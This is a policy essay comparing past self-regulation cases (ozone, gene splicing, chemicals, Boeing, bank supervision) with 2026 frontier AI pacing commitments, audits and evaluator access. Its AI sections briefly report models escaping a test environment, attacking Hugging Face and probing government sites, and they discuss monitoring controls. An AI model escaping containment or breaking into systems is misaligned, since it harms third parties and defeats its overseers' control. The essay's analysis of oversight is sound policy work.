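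Members used these powers quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and by 1998 they had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the protocol has halted 99% of world production of the chemicals it covers.

Self-reporting did not catch every violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Exposing the cheating took about six years, even though anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air.

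DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them altogether. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and also limited some of the substitutes. A company that supports new rules because it expects to profit from them is also betting on an untested arrangement.

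Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone agreement unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes. An AI developer has no comparable product to sell in place of a more capable model, unless customers start paying much more for safety.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

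Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms and copies it inside a living cell. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, so many laboratories could now do such experiments.

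In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For work with other animal genes, they asked only for caution. There was little precedent for such a pause. Physicists had withheld papers on nuclear fission in 1940 but kept experimenting.

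A laboratory that complied could lose a discovery to one that did not. Some biologists also feared that admitting to a danger would lead politicians to get involved. But the letter's signers were among those with the most to gain from the experiments, so it was hard to dismiss their request as an attempt to hold others back. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause, although nobody inspected them.

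The pause lasted about seven months for most of the work. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They disagreed about the risks for much of the meeting. On the third evening, lawyers told them that they could be liable for accidents and that outsiders might regulate them if they did not act. The next day a large majority accepted a plan to resume most experiments, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger.

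Some precautions were physical, ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Others were biological, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A short list of experiments, including work with genes from the most dangerous microbes, remained off limits. Only parts of the plan were new, because laboratories already handled dangerous germs at graded levels of containment.

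The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university whose scientists broke them could lose its grants. Private companies did not have to comply, though most said they would. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone and passed none.

The rules came under strain once money and prestige were at stake. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to copy the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work. In 1978 a Harvard group had to take its human insulin experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, avoided the restrictions by building the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover, and won the race.

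The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years, as experiments suggested the risks were smaller than people had feared, and had exempted most of the work by the early 1980s. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research, but that does not show that the pause prevented one. Many biologists later concluded that they had overestimated the danger.

The conference also had important gaps. Its organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists defined the problem as one of laboratory containment partly to keep control of it themselves.

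Biologists could pause voluntarily because only a few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, and their leaders knew one another. Most of these laboratories depended on a handful of public funders. Scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so a secret experiment would have done little for an academic career. Nobody had built billion-dollar facilities that a pause would leave idle. Genentech was not founded until April 1976, and anyone calling for a pause a few years later would have had to persuade investors as well as professors.

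### What the cases have in common

None of these groups tested its whole arrangement before adopting it, which is evidence that a lack of precedent isn't decisive. But each used some familiar parts. The utilities already had safety inspections, the governments had the Vienna Convention, and the biologists had methods of containment. The groups could also correct mistakes later. The ozone limits became stricter, the gene-splicing rules became looser, and INPO gained power as its reputation grew.

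All three groups expected a government to impose something worse if they did nothing. The NRC could close plants, the EPA was preparing its own limits on CFCs, and the biologists feared legislation. That expectation makes refusing an arrangement less attractive, even for parties that don't trust their rivals.

The participants also made only limited sacrifices. Better-run reactors earned more money, chemical companies could sell substitutes, and most biologists could resume their experiments after seven months. None of the arrangements required its members to fall behind in their main business for an unknown length of time. The cases are therefore better evidence that inspection and shared standards could be adopted for AI than that a long slowdown could be.

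The similarities among these three cases may not explain why people adopted the arrangements, because this section includes only arrangements that were adopted. The same features may be just as common among failures. Suppose that one in five proposed arrangements succeeds, and that a frightening event came before 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures. Learning that such an event has happened then raises the chance of success only from 20% to 22%. If a credible threat of regulation came before 90% of successes but only 30% of failures, learning of one would raise the chance from 20% to 43%. Nobody has the real figures, and we can't estimate them from three successes. We would need a list of proposals chosen without regard to outcome, including those that rivals rejected and those that they adopted but that failed to keep anyone safe.

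## Chemicals, aircraft and banks: oversight that fell short

Rivals can adopt a safety arrangement and carry on much as before, as American chemical companies seem to have done in the 1990s. Overseers can also have plenty of access to a company and still fail to restrain it. This happened with Boeing over the 737 MAX and with several large banks before 2008. Such failures affect whether AI developers would adopt a new arrangement, because a developer that expects its rivals to comply only on paper has little reason to comply fully itself.

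### What members of Responsible Care did

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The accident damaged every chemical company's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls suggested that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so no company could restore its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

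The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing cuts in waste but did not specify their size, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this approach, because it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another, and AI developers would face the same difficulty.

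King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants report each year to a federal register and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit that year. This kept a company from looking bad merely because it owned large plants or worked in a dirty branch of the industry.

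The companies that joined were larger and better known, and they polluted more than was typical for their sector. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had not made its members improve faster, but were less certain whether it had slowed them down.

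The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox estimate from company-level data that non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' rate was only about 2 points higher. Perhaps the programme helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or improved in ways the register does not measure, such as preventing accidents. But later estimates for the years up to 2001 put pollution from members' plants about 16% above that of comparable plants.

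### Why joining on paper can pay

King and Lenox describe membership as a possible smoke screen, because it makes good and bad companies look alike and a bad one can enjoy the group's reputation without earning it. The members were also protecting their reputation rather than the air and water, and a trade association can improve a reputation through advertising.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership brings a company goodwill worth 3. Completing the paperwork costs 1, and meeting the standard in full costs 4. If there are inspectors, they catch half of the companies that join only on paper and fine each of them 8.

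| What the company does | No inspectors | Inspectors and fines | Fines, plus a cost of 2 for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins and complies | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Joins on paper | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 | −2 |

A company may join an arrangement that has no inspectors without complying with it. If the arrangement adds inspectors and fines, the company leaves. It complies only if staying out is also expensive, as it was for American nuclear utilities. If AI developers are in a similar position, the version of the arrangement that attracts the most signatures may change their conduct the least.

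### What outside auditors added

In 2002 the chemical association responded to the criticism by saying that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and would have third parties verify a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King wrote that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

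Independent certification began in 2005. Companies had to let accredited auditors examine their headquarters and some of their plants, and had to renew their certificates every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be easy to miss.

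The auditors' task may explain these results. In an early draft of the emissions paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained that the certificate shows a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but does not set a limit on pollution. They also noted that by 2002 the law already required 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members had to do most of the same things, so certification could add less.

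The association still presents the audits as a strength. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that auditors visit nearly 1,200 plants and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut the programme caused.

Evaluators at AI companies could repeat the chemical auditors' mistake if they confirmed only that a developer had a safety policy and a committee to review it. To find out whether the developer was keeping to a waiting period, they would have to see what its newest model was doing.

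### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it relies on manufacturers' engineers for much of the work. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make certain decisions on its behalf and makes the rest itself. At Boeing, each of these employees examined the tests and documents for part of an aircraft and decided whether that part met the FAA's rules, while Boeing paid their salary. A dedicated FAA office supervised them and made the decisions the agency had kept.

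The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. False readings set it off repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

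The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 working hours from testing of the aircraft's electronics. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this plan.

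Boeing also had a warning from a session in its own simulator, in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four authorised employees who knew about the test had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

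The FAA did little to make up for this. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Hours later it got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's account in severe language, but less political inquiries reached similar conclusions about independence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also mentions signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised employees. The experts thought the FAA's office had too few specialists and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. They did not blame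 delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that it did not make the authorised employees independent enough.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) uses the 737 MAX as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, but it was more exactly a failure of delegated government oversight. Boeing and Airbus had not promised each other to go slowly, so the case doesn't show whether AI developers would keep such a promise. It is better evidence about binding rules. Even under a law that applied to all AI developers, each would have a reason to get through the required checks as quickly and cheaply as it could.

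The case also shows that access alone does not ensure effective oversight. Boeing's authorised employees could see far more than an outside evaluator usually can, and some knew about the dangers. But they worked for the company they were checking, and what they knew did not reach the regulator. METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position because they work for another organisation.

### Examiners who work inside banks

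Amodei gives bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve have long assigned permanent teams to the largest banks, often with desks in the banks' buildings. Federal law lets OCC examiners examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Banks can also show their supervisors legally privileged documents and keep the right to withhold them from others, whereas METR's team at Anthropic cannot see the company's privileged documents.

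The examiners' findings stay largely secret, however. Banks are not allowed to publish their examination reports or ratings, and customers usually learn of a serious problem only when the supervisor issues a formal public order.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. In his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, Beim described examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors and a search for consensus that weakened their findings. He also found that some officials who managed the relationship with a bank had become too deferential to it. One employee told him this had begun within three weeks on the job.

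The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and hired more specialists. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined its team at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and lost her job seven months later. She said her managers had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right. Journalists later published recordings she had secretly made at work, and some listeners thought they showed the deference Beim had described.

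Washington Mutual became the largest American bank to fail when it collapsed in 2008. A Senate investigation found that examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there in about five years. But senior officials at the agency relied on the bank's cooperation and took hardly any formal action until it was close to collapse. The agency was also getting more than a tenth of its income from the bank's fees. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, a Federal Reserve review similarly found that the Fed's own supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

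Regulators have tried to keep examiners from becoming deferential by moving them from bank to bank, but newly assigned examiners know less about the bank they oversee. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that staff changes in 2011 on the team supervising JPMorgan Chase had led to a loss of knowledge about the bank's investment office, which lost more than $6 billion the following year. An AI company's methods change faster than a bank's, so frequent rotation could do even more harm there.

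These reviews concentrate on failures, but bank supervision does seem to have some effect. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere. The largest banks' loans were less risky, and the banks did not grow more slowly or earn less. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether examiners make banks safer, but it shows more clearly that examiners can see a problem for years without anyone making the bank solve it.

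Unlike a bank examiner, METR, which evaluates AI companies' models, can publish much of what it finds, but it has no government agency behind it that could order Anthropic to stop. Publicity might persuade a company that cares about its reputation, but it would probably do less to restrain one that thought it was about to win the AI race.

### Six conditions compared

The table compares these cases with the three more successful ones: the inspection of American nuclear plants, the ozone treaty and the pause in gene-splicing experiments. The entries are judgements, and a question mark means the entry for AI is doubtful. An "affordable substitute" is a safer way of working that would let companies or researchers continue most of their work.

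| Condition | Nuclear | Ozone | Gene splicing | Chemicals | 737 MAX | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster beforehand | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Not recently | Yes | Partly (?) |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Partly (?) |
| Few actors | Dozens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, at the top | Yes (?) |
| Observable compliance | To inspectors | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | To examiners | Partly (?) |
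| Credible penalty | Yes | Yes | Later | No | In law | Used late | No |
| Affordable substitute | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Often | Yes, but slower | Yes | No (?) |

A disaster and a shared reputation led chemical companies to sign up, but apparently didn't make them clean up faster. Members' conduct seems to have depended more on whether they expected someone to impose a penalty. The gene-splicing pause is an exception, since biologists observed it before anyone could cut off their grants, but it lasted only about seven months. Six cases are too few to prove this, especially as the aviation and banking rules were never agreements between rivals.

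AI has had a visible accident but not a disaster. Amodei cites the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, but acknowledges that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The accident alarmed people in the industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since let evaluators in, but it did not convince President Trump of the danger.

Frontier AI companies only partly share a reputation. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. But Anthropic also competes for recruits and customers by presenting itself as more careful than its rivals. A company that gains business from a competitor's accident has less reason than a nuclear utility to help that competitor improve.

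Six companies signed the Accord, far fewer than the roughly 180 members of the chemical association. But the number of frontier developers could grow quickly if Chinese companies catch up. An agreement among six American companies could then leave out the most important rival, even if all six kept it.

Evaluators can observe some compliance, such as whether a company tests a model before release. Progress inside a company is harder to see, and even invited investigators may not get complete records at first, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. AI has nothing like the public register of toxic emissions that let two academics check an entire industry's promises without its permission.

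There is not yet any penalty for leaving or breaking an arrangement to slow down. The Accord is voluntary, including its several layers of audit, and evaluators work at a company only if it invites them. The government can restrict a developer, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June, but no law or agreement ties that power to a broken promise to slow down. Antitrust law also makes it risky for the companies to punish one another.

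The last entry is the most debatable. Unlike the CFC makers, an AI developer that slows down alone has no substitute to sell. But if all the leading developers slowed down together, each would lose fewer customers to rivals with better models and would save part of the high cost of training its next model. They might then be able to afford the slowdown even without a substitute, as long as no outsider caught up before it ended.

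## What frontier AI companies have agreed to and done

The leading developers' conduct gives some idea of whether they would accept a joint slowdown, though it is uncertain whether they could afford one. Since 2023 they have signed several voluntary safety agreements, none of which set a common limit on development speed. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

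### Promises made between 2023 and 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including promises to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Nine more companies had joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, but rivals could not have relied on their promises without a way to check.

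Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop shared safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This kind of cooperation requires little of the companies and doesn't slow any of them down.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu, made a much stronger promise. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later, and 12 of the 20 had published a safety policy by the spring of 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored those 12 policies between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Each company set its own thresholds, so it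 could keep the promise by choosing ones it did not expect to reach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. It was voluntary, but it gave companies a simple way to show that they were obeying a binding law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting to those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta and the other leading companies had all signed earlier promises that they could interpret for themselves, whereas a regulator would partly interpret this code.

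### What the safety policies say about rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, went further than any of these agreements. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. However, a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act.

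In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

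Anthropic's policy lists measures the company plans to take itself and measures it recommends for every developer, and the two lists differ a great deal in places. One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automated research. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests that this threshold is not remote. Anthropic recommends that, once it is reached, every developer make a strong case that neither a leading state nor a malicious insider could cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. The company itself plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, which might not be enough for it to make that case.

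Anthropic also says in the policy that it will aim to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Unlike the conditional commitment described earlier, this one lets Anthropic decide whether it is confident enough. A blogger at Tech Trenches made a similar but harsher criticism of Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did. He called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would never slow down.

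OpenAI and Google also addressed rivals in their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind noted in its framework of the same year that one developer's security measures are worth much less to society if others do not adopt them. OpenAI's clause applied only after a rival had acted, but Anthropic gave up its promise without waiting for a rival to act, writing in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

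These clauses are some of the best evidence for the view that no rival will move first. The company with the strictest promise withdrew it and gave the reason that view predicts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If other developers reasoned the same way, the withdrawal would have made a later agreement harder to reach, even one with better protection against cheating.

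### From OpenAI's first pause to the September statements

Anthropic kept asking for a joint slowdown after dropping its promise to pause alone. In June it wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). It wanted several companies in several countries to stop together under rules everyone could check, and planned to bring officials, scientists and competitors together to discuss how.

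OpenAI acted first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. It did so because of the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. Altman also asked the industry for common standards, but the company did not make its pause conditional on them.

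On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the heads of three rivals backed it within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early in the afternoon. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Microsoft's Satya Nadella later welcomed "deliberate pacing" too.

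The four statements differed in how much they committed each company to do. Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever his rivals did, and Altman promised the same kind of access. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He had just announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of its safety work. Musk and Hassabis endorsed an idea without saying what their companies would give up for it.

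OpenAI paused again that month, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. OpenAI later said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own models, so they are weaker evidence that it would slow down for everyone's sake. A company whose AI repeatedly breaks into other people's computers has good reason to stop and fix it anyway, because the company may otherwise face lawsuits, lose customers or damage its own systems. But the pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt frontier training at short notice, which some people had doubted a company in a race would do.

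### The Accord of 29 September

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord with President Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training as well as in use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
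2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The Accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

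The four layers set no limits on speed, such as a waiting period, a checkpoint or a cap on training. The first layer could cause a delay if monitoring revealed a problem during training, but the company would decide how serious the problem was and how long to spend on it. The Accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could pass their audits under very different standards.

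In the third layer, the auditor checks that a company's controls operate as intended, but the Accord does not specify how safe those controls must make a model. The chemical industry's certificates had the same weakness, and they had no measurable effect on emissions. Much will depend on the standards the companies write at their meetings.

Several technology leaders came to the White House but did not sign the Accord, including Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Declining to sign did not necessarily mean opposing the Accord. Nadella had publicly welcomed pacing only days before, and AMD and Palantir do not compete to train the most capable models. But Microsoft and Amazon had signed the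 2023 commitments, so the Accord began with fewer of the large technology companies than its predecessor.

The Accord had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators and, as thezvi noted, presented the agreements as a way of keeping its commitments under the Accord. It did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access, and the agreements fell well short of that promise. A joint text that everyone can sign may therefore give a company a lower standard than the one it had already set.

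The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic was to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business. The addition of METR later in October largely answered that criticism. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's system so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

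### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's own steps

On 30 November, Amodei published his proposals for legislation and described similar steps Anthropic was already taking. The table compares the proposals with those steps.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training or internal use, as well as before release | Has begun to assess the risks of training and internal use |
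| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block a model | Outside reviewers can criticise a model but not block it |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | METR has this access |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | Power to stop training or deployment if safeguards lag behind capability | A delay of at least six weeks, which Anthropic will end when it is satisfied |

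The law would go further in every row, and in most it would take a decision away from the company. Amodei argues that voluntary steps cannot be enough because a single company can endanger the public by backing out, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants companies that obey the new rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

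Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. It used the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed incidents.

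Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, citing a footnote to the essay, reported that smaller-scale work has continued and that Amodei expects it to recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

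Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can tell whether the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when it is ready to start. The delay was not new either, since Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had recently put off a training run for more than a month. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's team inside the company might be able to confirm the dates.

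Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day of the announcement, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. Still, it is one counterexample for any chief executive who fears that a slowdown would always cause a sell-off.

The 14-day wait sets Anthropic's capability research back by much less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model for that work. They can use the new model for safety work immediately. If the new model would let them work 10% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait sets them back by about 1.3 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about 5 to 8 days. If it would double their speed, the delays are 7 days and 30 to 45 days. The wait therefore causes little delay as long as AI adds only a little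 to the speed of research, but much more when self-improvement takes off, which is when the wait would be most useful, so a company that keeps a 14-day wait in 2026 has not yet faced much temptation to break it.

Even Anthropic has found it hard to turn pacing into legal text. A draft bill that the company had shown to a few congressional offices leaked in the autumn, and it left out the ideas from Amodei's first essay. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said some of those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to express them as policy. This is some of the most direct evidence that a lack of precedent can delay an arrangement, because it comes from a company that wants one. Mowshowitz criticized the draft in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that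 circulates a weak draft is telling Congress it would accept a weak law.

### What the other companies did next

OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and a rule requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would ask whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The second proposal is very close to Amodei's fifth principle, so the two leading companies asked for a form of checkpoint system on the same day.

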